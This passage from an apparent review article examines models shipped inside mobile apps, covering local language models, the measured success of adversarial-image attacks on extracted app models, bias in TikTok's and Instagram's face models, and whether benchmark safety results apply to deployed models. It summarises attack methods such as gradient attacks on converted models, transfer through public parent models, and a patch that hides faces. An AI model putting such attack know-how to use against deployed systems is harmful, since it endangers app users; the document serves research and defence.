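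Even models that run on the phone may be missing from the app package. Hau and colleagues show code from one app that checks whether the model file is already on the phone and downloads it if it isn't.

Early tests illustrate why developers preferred servers. In *Are We There Yet?*, Yan and Ding (2025) built an app that uses a phone's sensors to work out where its owner is and what they are doing. They ran four small language models on a Pixel 8 with 8 GB of memory, but only one, Gemma2-2B, gave meaningful answers. It took more than 30 seconds, while models in the cloud took less than 10. Two compressed Llama models failed on the phone but worked on a server without that compression. Yan and Ding checked the answers by hand and did not measure accuracy.

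A year later, one developer did ship local models, but used them for much less than he had planned. *Less Is More* describes five days of work in April 2026 on Palabrita, a word-guessing game for Android. The developer considered seven language models, ran three and kept two, so people who install the game can get different models depending on their phone's memory. Gemma 4 E2B, with about 2.6 billion parameters and a 2.6 GB file, is for phones with at least 8 GB of memory. Qwen3 0.6B, with about 600 million parameters, needs only 2 GB.

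The original plan was for the model to choose a word, give it a category and difficulty rating, and write five hints. In 30 to 50% of early attempts, the word had the wrong number of letters. Clearer instructions reduced this to about 10 to 15%, still too many for a game that depends on word length. The models also repeated words, switched languages and included the answer in a hint. By the fifth day, the game took its words from a prepared list and asked the model only for three short hints. If the model failed to provide them, the game displayed standard hints.

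On a Pixel 7 Pro, a hint took one to two seconds. Yan and Ding measured much longer times on a newer phone, but their task was more demanding. The error rates come from one developer's notes during a hurried project, so they are only rough guides to how often small models fail. Because of the final design, a safety tester who questions Qwen3 0.6B as a general chatbot would be testing abilities that players of this game can't easily reach.

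### Language models supplied by the phone

A developer can also use a language model that the phone already has. Google's *Gemini Nano*, a documentation page last updated in January 2026, describes how this works on Android. The model runs in AICore, a system service that also keeps it up to date. Apps can use it to summarise, proofread or rewrite text, describe images or recognise speech, and developers can write their own prompts through a more flexible interface.

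The model behind these functions depends on the phone. According to the Android Developers Blog (2025), all Pixel 10 Pro phones launched with nano-v3. The list of supported devices in *Less Is More*, from May 2026, gives nano-v2 for the Pixel 9 and Galaxy Z Fold7, and nano-v3 for the Pixel 10 and Galaxy S26. The same app can therefore give different answers on two phones, or change its behaviour after Google updates the model. Safety testers need to record the phone and the model version as well as the app.

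The terms in Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs* make developers solely responsible for the safety of their app's user experience, although they have limited control over the model. Palabrita's developer rejected AICore because it offered only Gemini Nano, gave him no control over how randomly the model chose its words and worked only on certain expensive phones. With LiteRT-LM, Google's software for running other language models, he could choose the model and keep the same version.

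Researchers could test Gemma 4, whose weights anyone can download, to get indirect evidence about Gemini Nano. The conference organiser AI Engineer (2026) links Nano's architecture to Gemma 4 in its notes on a talk by Google staff. But models with the same architecture can have different weights and safety training, and quantisation could add further differences in what each model refuses.

In June 2025, Apple announced a similar arrangement, the Foundation Models framework, which lets apps use an on-device language model with about 3 billion parameters. The census of Apple's system models almost certainly doesn't include this model. The weights that Agyemang and colleagues inventoried total 763 MiB, of which 370 MiB appears to be ordinary 32-bit numbers. The remaining 393 MiB is too small to hold a model with 3 billion parameters, which would take up about 715 MiB even at 2 bits per weight.

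As of October 2026, no research team appears to have published a large census of on-device language models. A tool like the one by Liu and colleagues could count the apps that contain calls to Gemini Nano or Apple's model. Researchers would also need data from users' phones to find out which versions people use.

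## Adversarial attacks tested on extracted models

When Deng and colleagues ran standard attack tools on 245 unique models from Android apps, the tools defeated only 6.53% of them. After the team adapted the attacks to the models, the figure rose to 47.35%. They concluded that models in apps are harder to attack than the ones researchers commonly use. But the 6.53% mainly reflects how few of the models the tools could process, and the 47.35% may be too low because of how the team counted and attacked the models.

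### What counted as a defeat

The team sampled 50 pictures for each class that a model recognises and used up to nine attack methods on them. An attack could change each pixel value by at most 16 of the 255 brightness steps. This limit is generous compared with the 2019 study by Lin and colleagues, which went no higher than 9 and reached a different conclusion about quantised models. An attack defeated a model if it produced adversarial examples that caused any wrong answer for 80% of the sampled pictures.

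This gives the paper's two attack success rates, for pictures (samples) and for models:

ASRₛ = pictures that fool the model / pictures attacked

ASRₘ = models on which at least one attack reaches an ASRₛ of 80% / models counted

Suppose the best attack fools three models on 79% of their pictures and a fourth on 100%. Its average success rate is 84%, but ASRₘ is 25% because its success rate on three of the four models is just below the threshold.

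The team could not tell what some models' outputs meant, so they started those attacks from random samples. A successful attack on these models changed the output, but the original output may have been wrong.

### Models tested and models defeated

The results look very different when grouped by how the team gained access to each model.

| Access to the model | Models | Defeated | Share defeated |
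|---|---|---|---|
| Attack tools worked without adaptation | 21 | 16 | 76% |
| Team first reconstructed the input | 156 | 80 | 51% |
| Team first extracted the model from a running app | 27 | 7 | 26% |
| Team could only send queries to the running app | 41 | 13 | 32% |
| All | 245 | 116 | 47% |

The 6.53% is the 16 models in the first row divided by all 245. It combines two quantities:

16/245 = 21/245 × 16/21, or 6.5% = 8.6% × 76%.

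The tools could test 21 of the models (8.6%) as they were, and successfully attacked 76% of those. Nobody had yet attacked the other 224, so they should not count as having survived. The 76% is imprecise because the sample is small (95% interval 53 to 92%), but even the bottom of that range is eight times the headline figure.

The success rate was lower for the 156 models that needed a reconstructed input. Some of these models may be more robust, but reconstruction errors could also explain the difference. The team's tool identified 94 preprocessing operations, such as resizing and normalisation, across the whole collection. That is fewer than the number of models that needed input preparation, so the tool may have prepared images incorrectly for some of them.

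### Which models belong in the total

Deng and colleagues write that they attacked only image models because they had too few models of other types to draw conclusions. Yet 245 is the number of all unique models in their collection, and some almost certainly do not process images. Their review of the 245 found two malware detectors, and one custom operator in the collection is called TextEncoder3.

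If the total includes models that the team never attacked, the table counts them as undefeated. The paper does not give the number of unique image models, but 70% of the 960 model copies were image models. If the same share applied to the unique models, about 172 of them would be image models, and the 116 defeated models would be 67% of those.

Alternatively, the team may have attacked the other types too. Their tool could draw test inputs from public collections of sound and text, and the paper reports the accuracy of all 245 models on its test data. If they did, the 47% is correct and the statement about image models is wrong. The success rate after adaptation could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 47% to about two thirds, before considering how strong the attacks were.

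### White-box attacks without gradients

Six of the nine methods were white-box attacks, which need gradients. Of the 177 unprotected models, 98 were in TensorFlow Lite format, which Deng and colleagues believed nobody could convert into a form with gradients.

Even so, the C&W attack defeated 80 of the 177 models. At least one of the 80 must have been a TensorFlow Lite model, and probably many more were, because otherwise C&W must have defeated every model in the other formats. The team describes rewriting *transfer attacks*, which work through a substitute network, for TensorFlow Lite. Some of the results listed as white-box therefore probably come from transfer attacks, which are usually weaker.

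The ranking of the methods also suggests this.

| Attack | Defeated, of 21 models tested without adaptation | Defeated, of 156 models with a reconstructed input |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, one step | 14 | 63 |
| Basic iterative method | 13 | 51 |
| Projected gradient descent (PGD) | 16 | 52 |
| Momentum iterative method | 15 | 45 |
| DeepFool | 14 | 56 |
| C&W | 14 | 66 |

The second, third and fourth methods repeat the gradient-sign step many times within the same overall limit. With exact gradients, they can adjust direction after each step, so they normally do at least as well as the one-step attack. On the 21 models, the methods were about equally successful. Of the 156 models, the one-step attack defeated 63, while the repeated versions defeated only 45 to 52.

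That ranking is common in transfer attacks because repeated steps tend to overfit the altered image to the substitute model. Badly chosen step sizes could also produce it, so it is only supporting evidence.

The team did not test all three black-box methods on the same set of models, so the totals are not directly comparable. They ran NES, which estimates the gradient from the model's scores, and the boundary attack on all 245 models, but ran attacks through a trained substitute on only 68. They judged NES the most effective because it defeated 43 models, while the boundary attack defeated 33 and the substitute method 12. Among the 68 models tested with all three, NES defeated 12, the boundary attack 13 and the substitute method 12.

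### The same kind of attack with real gradients

Zhou and colleagues measured how much difference real gradients make, using the nine image classifiers whose accuracy they had compared before and after conversion to PyTorch. They tested each original TensorFlow Lite model with two sets of altered pictures. They made one set with gradients from the converted copy and the other with gradients from a similar public model fine-tuned on their own pictures, as an attacker without the conversion tool might do.

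The test pictures numbered 848 for the fruit classifier and 10,000 for each of the others. Success rates are shares of the pictures that the original model had classified correctly. The team measured the size of a change by its L2 distance,

d = √Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²,

where xᵢ and x′ᵢ are a pixel value before and after the attack. These are the results for PGD:

| Classifier | Converted copy, d = 0.01 | Converted copy, d = 0.1 | Converted copy, d = 1.0 | Similar public model, d = 1.0 |
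|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | 2.9% | 28.1% | 99.6% | 4.0% |
| Skin cancer | 1.9% | 20.6% | 100% | 3.0% |
| ImageNet objects | 89.0% | 96.1% | 99.7% | 10.2% |
| Sign language | 0.6% | 31.1% | 100% | 12.4% |
| Plants | 72.3% | 80.4% | 99.9% | 41.4% |
| Cassava disease | 58.0% | 67.1% | 99.9% | 30.9% |
| Plant disease | 0.8% | 14.8% | 100% | 2.0% |
| Insects | 41.8% | 53.8% | 96.3% | 23.9% |
| Birds | 56.0% | 68.0% | 99.5% | 27.7% |

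The paper's best-known result is that the attack success rate rose from 10.23% to 89.03% with changes a hundred times smaller. Both rates come from the ImageNet row and are for one model, although the team had converted 226 models. The comparison also varies both the source of the gradients and the size of the change. When the size of the change was the same, at a distance of 1.0, the rates for that model were 10.23% and 99.65%.

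The ImageNet classifier was also the easiest of the nine to fool. At a distance of 0.01, the attack fooled four of the others on fewer than 3% of pictures. At 1.0, it fooled every model on at least 96%, while pictures prepared on the similar public models fooled them in 2 to 41% of cases.

Real gradients made even more difference to *targeted* attacks, in which the attacker chooses the wrong answer in advance. At a distance of 1.0, these attacks succeeded on 72% to nearly 100% of pictures with the converted copy and on at most 11% with the similar model. In a medical app, the harm can depend on which wrong answer the model gives. Someone who wants a melanoma to pass as harmless gains nothing if the model mistakes it for another cancer.

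The results at 0.01 may not apply to ordinary picture files. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If these run from 0 to 1 and the file stores 256 brightness levels, the smallest possible change to a value is 1/255. A total distance of 0.01 then allows only six values to change by one level each. Feeding numbers straight into the model allows finer changes, but saving the picture would round them away. At a distance of 1.0, about 65,000 values can change by one level.

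### Whether models in apps are harder to attack

How many of the nine classifiers are defeated depends heavily on the attack method. With the 80% threshold and a distance of 1.0, PGD defeats all nine when it uses the converted copies and none when it uses similar public models. A tester who used only the public models would conclude that all nine were robust.

Deng and colleagues also allowed larger changes. For a picture of the same size, changing every value by 16/255 gives a distance of

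16/255 × √150,528 ≈ 24.

Their attacks could therefore change pictures far more than Zhou and colleagues' attacks could, yet they defeated only about half of the models. At least for the 98 unprotected TensorFlow Lite models, many of the attacks more likely failed because the gradients were weak than because the models were unusually robust.

That doesn't mean attacks using real gradients would succeed against all 245 models. Zhou and colleagues chose their nine models because large public image datasets existed for them, and some came from TensorFlow Hub rather than from apps. All nine were classifiers, whereas the app collection also included detectors and other kinds of model.

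Some models in apps may also be harder to fool because of their task. Deng and colleagues found that attacks generally succeeded more often on models with more than about ten classes, over 100 layers and over 20,000 neurons. An attack on a classifier with 1,000 labels can succeed by making it confuse two breeds of dog, but a classifier with two labels has only one possible wrong answer. In one example consistent with this pattern, the team used a perturbation limit of 0.14, more than twice the limit in their main test, to make a nudity filter found in 19 apps label a picture of a dog as explicit.

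The published results are good evidence that models in apps are harder to test with standard tools, but much weaker evidence that they are harder to fool. To settle the question, researchers would have to attack benchmark models and app models on the same task, with the same access to gradients and the same limit on the attack, and report both results in the same unit.

### Attacks through similar public models

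Before conversion tools like REOM were available, researchers exploited the fact that many developers fine-tune public models. In their 2021 survey, Huang and colleagues used eleven methods to attack ten models derived from MobileNet. For each one, they created the altered images using the most similar public model. They report that their attacks succeeded on all ten apps.

This standard is much looser than the 80% rule. Each model was tested on 110 altered versions of ten pictures, and one wrong answer was enough for the app to count as successfully attacked. On average, 23% of the altered pictures succeeded. Only one of the ten models, the skin cancer classifier from Palm Doctor, reached 80% under any attack and would count under the stricter rule.

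For comparison, the team also prepared "blind" attacks using randomly chosen public models. These succeeded on 7% of pictures, so knowing the parent appeared to triple the success rate. But the blind results are suspiciously similar from one attack to the next. For an app that identifies Pokémon, all eleven blind attacks succeeded on exactly two of the ten pictures. For the skin cancer model, ten succeeded on three pictures and one on four.

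Different attacks would be unlikely to agree so closely. A simpler explanation is that the models misclassified those pictures even before they were altered. The success rate is calculated over all ten pictures, and the paper does not mention excluding any that the model already got wrong. If the blind successes were ordinary errors, the attacks through the parent models fooled the app models on about 16% of pictures.

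Huang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.93 between a model's similarity to its parent and the success of attacks on it. The Pokémon and skin cancer models are the two most similar to their parents and also have the highest blind rates. Subtracting each model's blind rate from its attack success rate lowers the correlation to about 0.76. A relationship is still plausible, since a model that keeps nearly all its parent's weights should share many of its weaknesses, but ten models are too few to show the relationship's exact form.

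*Smart App Attack*, by Huang and Chen, extended the approach. According to the 2026 review by Huang and colleagues, it succeeded against 38 of 53 apps (71.7%). All 53 contained a model fine-tuned from an identified public parent, so the percentage does not describe apps in general. The 38 are a third of the 114 apps in that collection with models from outside Google's vision kit, and about 10% of the 394 with any TensorFlow Lite model. Nobody tested apps outside the 53 in this way, so those shares do not measure how many apps are safe.

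Zhou and colleagues effectively tested the same idea on many more pictures, because their comparison method also used fine-tuned public models related to the target. That method succeeded 2 to 41% of the time at a distance of 1.0, which suggests that having a model with the same parent helps an attacker, but much less than having the target model itself.

### Fooling the extracted model and fooling the app

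Most of these experiments fed altered pictures to a model outside its app. To affect someone using the app, an altered picture must also reach the model in nearly the same form, and the app must act on the wrong answer. Suppose 90% of altered pictures fool the extracted model, but only 70% of those still work after the app resizes and compresses them. Then at most 63% can fool the running app.

Extraction seems to introduce few errors. Deng and colleagues gave the same inputs to extracted models and to the originals in their apps, and 98.55% of the models gave closely matching outputs. Changes to an image before it reaches the model matter more. The team tested JPEG compression and another method that slightly alters the pixels as defences on 20 app models. On average, 17% of the adversarial examples stopped working. A messaging app that compresses photos could have a similar effect, even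 if the compression isn't meant to stop attacks.

A few experiments came closer to testing the complete app. Deng and colleagues could not load 41 of the models outside their apps, so they sent altered inputs to these models inside the running apps and defeated 13. This kept the original model in place but bypassed the camera. In the dashcam app Nexar, eight of ten altered pictures made the traffic-light model give the answer the team had chosen. The team suggests that someone could mislead a driver by attaching an altered sign to the car in front, but does not report testing this on the road.

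They also tested MTCNN, a face-detection system they found in 31 apps. In one of these apps, adding a small patch to the face hid it from the detector in five pictures, though the team did not report how many they tried. Guyomard and colleagues went further in their test of SafetyCore. They altered harmless pictures and sent them to a phone, where Google Messages blurred them. None of these tests used enough examples to estimate how often an attack would work in ordinary use.

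The attacker also needs a way to supply the input. Huang and colleagues argue in their 2026 review that this is often unrealistic, because the phone's owner normally chooses the model's input. They conclude that access to a model does not directly make the whole app exploitable. Huang also led both studies of attacks through similar public models, so the criticism applies to his own work.

The argument is strongest for apps like Palm Doctor. Its skin cancer model was the easiest to fool in the 2021 test, but an outsider would have trouble getting an altered picture into the app because users photograph their own skin. The argument is much weaker for apps that process material from strangers, since anyone can send a picture to a messaging app or a text to an SMS filter. In an identity check, the attacker may be the person holding the phone, who already controls the input. A model's attack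 success rate is therefore a poor guide to risk without information about who supplies its inputs and what the app does with its outputs.

### The evidence in 2026

*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 17 studies of attacks and 44 of defences, published from 2019 to 2025. Six of the attack studies concern adversarial examples. The review also reports two results from 2024. TIM, a tool that rebuilds an app's input-handling code and a differentiable version of its model, found potential weaknesses in 47% of the apps tested. A black-box attack, abbreviated as CYA, had an average success rate of 66.6% across ten apps.

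The percentages in this literature look comparable but count different things.

| Work | Headline result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | 47% | Models, out of 245, that an attack fooled on at least 80% of pictures |
| Zhou and colleagues | 89% | Correctly classified pictures, for one ImageNet classifier |
| Huang and colleagues (2021) | 100% | Models, out of ten, with at least one wrong answer to an altered picture |
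| *Smart App Attack* | 72% | Apps, out of 53, with a model fine-tuned from a known parent |
| TIM | 47% | Apps with a potential weakness, in a test of 1,250 |
| CYA (2024) | 67% | Average attack success rate across ten apps |
| *Beyond the Model* | 82% | Apps, out of 320, into whose preprocessing the researchers inserted malicious code |

The 47% figures from TIM and from Deng and colleagues match by coincidence, since one is a share of apps and the other a share of unique models. For the attack in the last row, the attacker must alter the app, so a victim would have to install the altered version.

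In their review, Tsiatsikas and colleagues list the 89.03% success rate next to "244 TFLite models", although the rate comes from a single classifier. They also describe *Smart App Attack* as succeeding on more than 70% of real-world Android apps, without limiting the figure to apps with fine-tuned models. The 17 attack studies they cover do not include the one by Deng and colleagues, which is one of the largest tests of this kind.

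None of the 44 defence studies in the review focuses on adversarial examples. About half focus on preventing people from stealing or copying models, which can make a white-box attack harder but doesn't correct a model's mistakes. One general method for defending against adversarial examples is *adversarial training*, which adds altered pictures to the training data. Deng and colleagues found that it stopped 37.5% of adversarial examples from working on the same 20 app models and took an average of 2.8 hours per model. They found no evidence that any app in their collection used this or a similar defence.

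## Whether benchmark results carry over to deployed models

Suppose researchers find that a new defence halves the attack success rate on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and a company wants to know whether it would also help the small face detector in its banking app. The surveys give reasons for doubt, but a list of differences between the two models is not enough to answer the question.

The case for doubt has three premises and a conclusion:

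1. Researchers test safety methods on benchmark models.
2. Deployed models differ from benchmark models in some property.
3. That property changes the result of the test.
4. The result may therefore not hold for deployed models.

The surveys and the research they discuss support the first two premises well. The claim that a property changes the result needs separate evidence for each property, because some differences have no effect. For example, replacing a model's layer names with random characters makes the file look unfamiliar but leaves every output the same. Showing that app models are different is therefore not enough to show that benchmark results don't apply to them.

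Some kinds of results also carry over more easily than others. Researchers first showed on benchmark models that small changes to a picture can fool a neural network, and they have since confirmed it on models from many apps. A finding that one attack is stronger than another carries over only if changing the model affects both attacks similarly. A specific attack success rate, such as 90%, is the least likely to carry over because it was measured on one model and one set of pictures.

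### Evidence for each property

The best evidence comes from experiments that change one property of a model and keep the rest the same. In the table, "strong" means such experiments on several models changed the result of a safety test. "Moderate" means the experiments were small or unlike ordinary use, and "weak" means researchers only compared different models, so something else could explain the result.

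| Property | Best evidence that it changes a safety result | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | Attack success and refusal rates changed when researchers compressed the same network | Strong, but the direction varies |
| File format | Attacks worked far more often when testers could convert the file and obtain gradients | Strong for what testers measure, weak for how the model behaves |
| Preprocessing | Compressing or slightly altering pictures stopped 17% of adversarial examples on 20 app models | Moderate |
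| Reuse | Attacks on ten app models worked more often when prepared on each model's public parent | Moderate |
| Task | Attacks generally worked more often on models with more than about ten classes | Weak |
| Size | Attacks generally worked more often on models with over 100 layers | Weak |
| Custom operators | They stopped a tool from converting a few models, but this says nothing about robustness | None |

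Deng and colleagues report the results for both task and size, but the two effects are hard to separate because models with many classes are often deep as well. A fairly simple experiment could help. Researchers could train the same MobileNet on the same pictures with the labels grouped into 2, 10 or 100 classes, repeat this with a larger and a smaller network, and attack all the models under the same limits.

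The model's task also matters, and the grade doesn't account for it. A face detector needs a different test from a classifier, regardless of how the classifier scored.

### The original model, the shipped file and the whole app

A safety test can examine the original model before conversion, the file the developer ships, or the whole app. In their 2026 review, Huang and colleagues divide an on-device AI system into four parts: the code that prepares the input, the model file, the runtime, and the hardware that protects the computation. A test of the whole app covers all four, whereas a test of the shipped file covers only the model file and the tester's runtime, which may not be the one on the phone.

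Some problems can be detected only with the original model and its training records, not from the app or the shipped file. For example, if photographs of the same mole are in both the training set and the test set, the developer's accuracy figure will be too high.

Other problems appear only after conversion. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) warns that a conversion can preserve a model's accuracy and still reverse its decisions for a few percent of users. Suppose an app decides whether each of 1,000 people is an adult, and the original model is right about 900 of them. The converted model gets 20 of those 900 wrong but is right about 20 of the other 100. Its accuracy is still 90%, yet 40 people (4%) get a different decision.

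For yes-or-no decisions about n people, let b be the number of decisions that become wrong and c the number that become right. Then

change in accuracy = (c − b) / n

share of decisions that change = (c + b) / n.

Developers who check only the accuracy see the difference between b and c and can miss a large total.

Converting a model doesn't have to change its behaviour much. *MobileAgeNet* (2026), which presents a small network for estimating age from a face, reports stable behaviour after conversion from ONNX to TensorFlow Lite. The test compared the average error of both versions on the same pictures. The result is reassuring overall, but an average could miss a few important changes. If the first version estimates a person's age as 17.9 and the second as 18.1, the average error barely changes, but an app for adults would admit the person only with the second version.

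Testing a whole app can reveal that it makes poor use of a working model. In *A Picture is Worth 500 Labels*, West, Thiemt and colleagues (2024) found a model in Instagram for finding the most noticeable part of a picture so that the app can crop to it, but the crop always seemed to be exactly centred. The model may have been faulty, or the app may not have used its output. Someone who tested only the model file might find that it works and never learn that it makes no difference to the user.

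### Bias in TikTok's and Instagram's models

West and colleagues tested whether the image models in TikTok and Instagram work equally well for different groups of people. Their study is one of the few tests of bias in models running inside popular apps. At the time, TikTok had over 1.2 billion users and Instagram over 2.1 billion.

Neither app was easy to examine. TikTok ran its image models entirely in compiled code and stored them in a private format, so earlier surveys' search methods would not have found them. The team modified Android to record the functions that apps call, then searched the records for values between 0 and 1 that might be probabilities. They found messages containing a face count, an estimated age and a value named "boy_prob", which they took to be the probability that the person was male. TikTok produced these messages whenever the camera was on, even if the user had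 not chosen a filter.

#### Age and gender in TikTok

To test TikTok, the researchers displayed faces on a screen in a dark room, pointed a Pixel 4 phone at it and recorded the app's estimates over two weeks. The pictures came from FairFace, a public collection with labels for age range, gender and seven racial groups. The researchers analysed 44,903 pictures in which TikTok detected exactly one face.

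The model greatly overestimated the ages of young children. For those aged 0 to 2, the median estimate was 13, which is TikTok's minimum age for an account. If the app had enforced the limit using this estimate alone, at least half of the pictures of babies and toddlers would have passed. The median estimates for older people were more accurate and fell within the correct range at around 40. Age estimates for young people were most accurate for Asian faces, and gender scores were least certain for Black people.

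The phone was photographing a screen, which can change colours and fine detail. This may have added to the errors for young children, but those errors are so large that it probably can't explain all of them. Showing the same pictures to a public age model through the same phone would help measure this effect. The results also leave out every picture in which TikTok found no face. If TikTok missed some groups' faces more often than others', the study would understate the disparity.

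#### Concepts in Instagram

Instagram ran a different kind of model when a user selected a picture for a Reel, its short-video format. The model scored a 224-by-224-pixel image from 0 to 1 on each of 512 concepts, such as "beard", "child" and "great_wall_of_china". The app selected the ten highest scores for further processing. West and colleagues used a script to feed pictures to the model through the app's own functions, so this test did not involve a screen or camera.

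Public collections had too few labelled examples of features such as jewellery and glasses, so the team generated faces with an image model. They produced 28,919 image-concept pairs in eight groups and checked about 89% of the images by hand. For each group, they calculated the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the probability that a random image with the feature scores higher than a random image without it. A model that guesses would get 50%.

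| Concept | Lowest AUC | Highest AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 78.0%, Asian women | 94.2%, White men |
| Sunglasses | 81.9%, Indian women | 96.4%, White men |
| Blonde | 71.4%, White men | 99.3%, Black women |
| Jewellery | 55.6%, White women | 70.5%, White men |
| Hair | 34.6%, Indian women | 57.2%, Black men |

The model did not consistently favour one group. It recognised glasses best on White men but was worst at recognising their blonde hair. The "hair" results are near or below chance for every group, so this concept may not mean what the researchers assumed. They checked the meaning of 87 concepts against ImageNet pictures and left more than 400 unchecked. Generated faces can also differ from photographs in ways that affect the scores. For example, the study includes an AUC for "beard" on women, so the test set must have contained pictures labelled as bearded women.

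West and colleagues also looked for associations unrelated to the pictures' content. They replaced each background with plain grey and compared the average scores between groups. The Great Wall of China score was highest for Asian women, and the nudity score was highest for White men. Some odd associations are likely among hundreds of concepts, but a link between a landmark and an ethnic group is hard to dismiss as a labelling problem.

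#### What the study adds to the carry-over question

Earlier research found that other face-analysis systems work less well for some groups of people, and the TikTok results confirm that a widely used deployed model can have the same kind of bias. They do not show how to predict the size of that bias from a benchmark, because it also depends on the test pictures. For example, *Are Commercial Face Detection Models as Biased as Academic Models?* (2022) reports that academic face detectors had tiny gender differences in robustness to noise on two collections of photographs and larger ones on a third.

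The study also doesn't establish that the errors harmed anyone, because the researchers could not find out what either app did with the scores. TikTok's chief executive had told the US Congress that the company would compare users' stated ages with their videos, but the researchers did not confirm that it used this model to do so. *A Glimpse Into the Pandora's Box*, their later article in Communications of the ACM, reports that TikTok saved the results to an encrypted file on the phone and that they found no evidence of the data leaving the phone.

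### How weighting changes a failure rate

Suppose a survey finds three unique models. A robust one is in 110 apps, and two fragile ones are in one app each. The failure rate can be very high or very low, depending on how the researchers weight the models. In general,

failure rate = Σ wᵢfᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where fᵢ is 1 if model i fails the test and 0 if it passes, and wᵢ is its weight.

Suppose each of the 110 apps in the example has 100,000 installs, for a total of 11 million. One fragile model is in an app with 100 million installs, and the other is in an app with 1 million.

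| Unit with equal weight | Calculation | Failure rate | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique model | 2 / 3 | 67% | How often do the different models fail? |
| Model copy | 2 / 112 | 1.8% | If we pick a random copy from these apps, how likely is it to fail? |
| Install | 101 million / 112 million | 90% | What share of the installed copies fail? |

All three rates are correct, but they have different uses. Someone studying how well developers build models needs the rate for unique models, while an app store counting the apps to be repaired needs the rate for copies. The install-weighted rate is the most useful of the three for estimating how many people have a faulty model. The example with installs is plausible, since Almeida and colleagues note that a few apps receive most downloads.

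Deng and colleagues defeated four of the eight unique models that used private formats, or 50%. Those eight models account for 238 copies, but the published attack results don't show which four were defeated. The share of copies defeated could therefore be anywhere from 2% (4 of 238), if each defeated model was in only one app, to 98% (234 of 238), if each undefeated model was in only one app.

Even an install-weighted rate treats every failure as equally harmful. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), which gives advice on testing quantised language models, recommends weights that reflect real traffic and the harm errors cause. A wrong emoji suggestion would then count for much less than an identity check that accepts the wrong person, although people can reasonably disagree about exactly how harmful each is.

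### Objections to the carry-over argument

#### Many deployed models descend from public ones

Almeida and colleagues concluded from their 2021 survey that developers tend to choose simple off-the-shelf models. Deng and colleagues collected 245 unique models, and 47% of them came from three families of published networks: 84 were MobileNets, 18 were SqueezeNets and 13 were EfficientNets. A researcher who tests these networks may therefore be testing models closely related to many of those on people's phones.

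This is a good reason to use MobileNet in safety research instead of only ResNet-50 or VGG, but a weaker reason to trust the exact results. Ten app models related to MobileNet gave very different results under the same attacks, and pictures prepared on similar public models were much less effective than those prepared on the target itself. A tester who knows the public parent model has a good idea of where to look for weaknesses, but still has to measure them in the deployed model.

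#### Benchmarks only need to compare methods

Two research teams can find out whose attack is stronger by testing both on the same ResNet-50, just as a clinical trial can show that one drug works better than another even if its volunteers are not typical patients. On this view, the number of apps that contain a ResNet-50 doesn't matter to the comparison.

The objection is right that a fair comparison needs a common model. But the better attack on a benchmark might be worse on app models, just as the better drug in the trial might be worse for patients with another illness. In the tests by Deng and colleagues, PGD did better than the one-step gradient method when no adaptation was needed, but worse when the team had to reconstruct the input. Whatever the cause, a tester who relied on the usual ranking would often have picked the less effective attack. Repeating a comparison on a handful of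 deployed models would catch such reversals without a representative sample.

#### Language models on servers matter more

Most app models can do only one narrow task, and a mistake by a photo filter does almost no harm. A large language model on a server can write code, give medical advice and act on a user's behalf, so its worst failures could be far more serious. Its developer can also test the deployed model directly. Huang and colleagues also point out that many attacks on on-device models depend on demanding assumptions. Safety researchers with limited time could reasonably spend most of it on the server models.

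This argument about priorities is persuasive, but it does not make benchmark results any more applicable to apps. The stakes are also not always low, since some app models do security-critical jobs, and an error in an age check can affect millions of children if the app is popular enough. It is sensible to choose app models for testing by what they do and how many people use them, which would exclude most photo filters.

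#### The surveys are old

Most of the large app crawls took place between 2018 and 2022, before language models were common on phones. Apps can also replace individual models soon after a study. Researchers who had studied Instagram examined it again after publishing their results and found a new model with more than 1,500 concepts, according to Communications of the ACM. The bias measurements for the 512-concept model may no longer describe the model Instagram's users have.

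The objection is correct that nobody should use a 2021 percentage as an estimate for 2026. But the carry-over argument depends only on deployed models still differing in ways that matter, and newer work provides some evidence that they do. The census by Agyemang and colleagues found many system models unlike the usual image benchmarks, and recent studies of quantised language models show that compression can change safety behaviour. Rapid change is also a reason to test deployed models more often, since a test result no longer applies once the developer replaces the model.

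### How mobile benchmark suites choose their models

Researchers who want more realistic test models could start with the suites that industry uses to compare phone speeds. The designers had to choose networks that run on real devices, although they were not trying to measure safety.

*MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019) uses a heavy and a light network for image classification. The heavy one is ResNet-50, which the designers kept to match their training benchmark. For the light one, they chose the first version of MobileNet over the second because more people used it. This is close to choosing the most widely used model, though they considered only two versions of one design.

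In *MLPerf Mobile Inference Benchmark*, which covers phones and laptops, Reddi, Kanter and colleagues (2020) chose mature networks that work on many kinds of chip and avoided designs that were still changing.

| Task | Network | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | MobileNetEdgeTPU | 4 million |
| Object detection, first version | SSD-MobileNet v2 | 17 million |
| Object detection, second version | MobileDet-SSD | 4 million |
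| Labelling every pixel | DeepLab v3+ with MobileNet v2 | 2 million |
| Answering questions about a text | MobileBERT | 25 million |

At 8-bit precision, the networks with 2 to 4 million parameters would take up about 2 to 4 MB, close to the 4.35 MB average that Deng and colleagues report for app models. ResNet-50 would take up about 25 MB. The suite's mix of tasks is also closer to what the app surveys found than a set of ImageNet classifiers would be, but it has no model for faces or identity documents.

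The suite allows phone makers to optimise the networks as long as they keep enough accuracy. For image classification, the minimum is 98% of the 32-bit model's 76.19% accuracy, or about 74.7%. This prevents a company from winning with a fast but inaccurate model. But the rule covers only overall accuracy, so a phone could meet it and still give different answers from the original model on many pictures. Reddi and colleagues also acknowledge that phones often run apps whose models the hardware designers don't know.

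*Comparison and Benchmarking of AI Models and Frameworks on Mobile Devices* (2020) presents the AIoTBench suite, which covers a wider range of architectures on the grounds that developers often adapt one network to several tasks. Each network comes in versions for TensorFlow Lite, Caffe2 and PyTorch Mobile. Safety researchers could use such a suite to keep the network the same and change only the runtime, which would help test whether benchmark results carry over to deployed models.

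### Proposals for testing shipped models

Several proposals in research papers from 2026 would make testing the shipped file a routine part of releasing a model. They do not bind developers, but they are practical.

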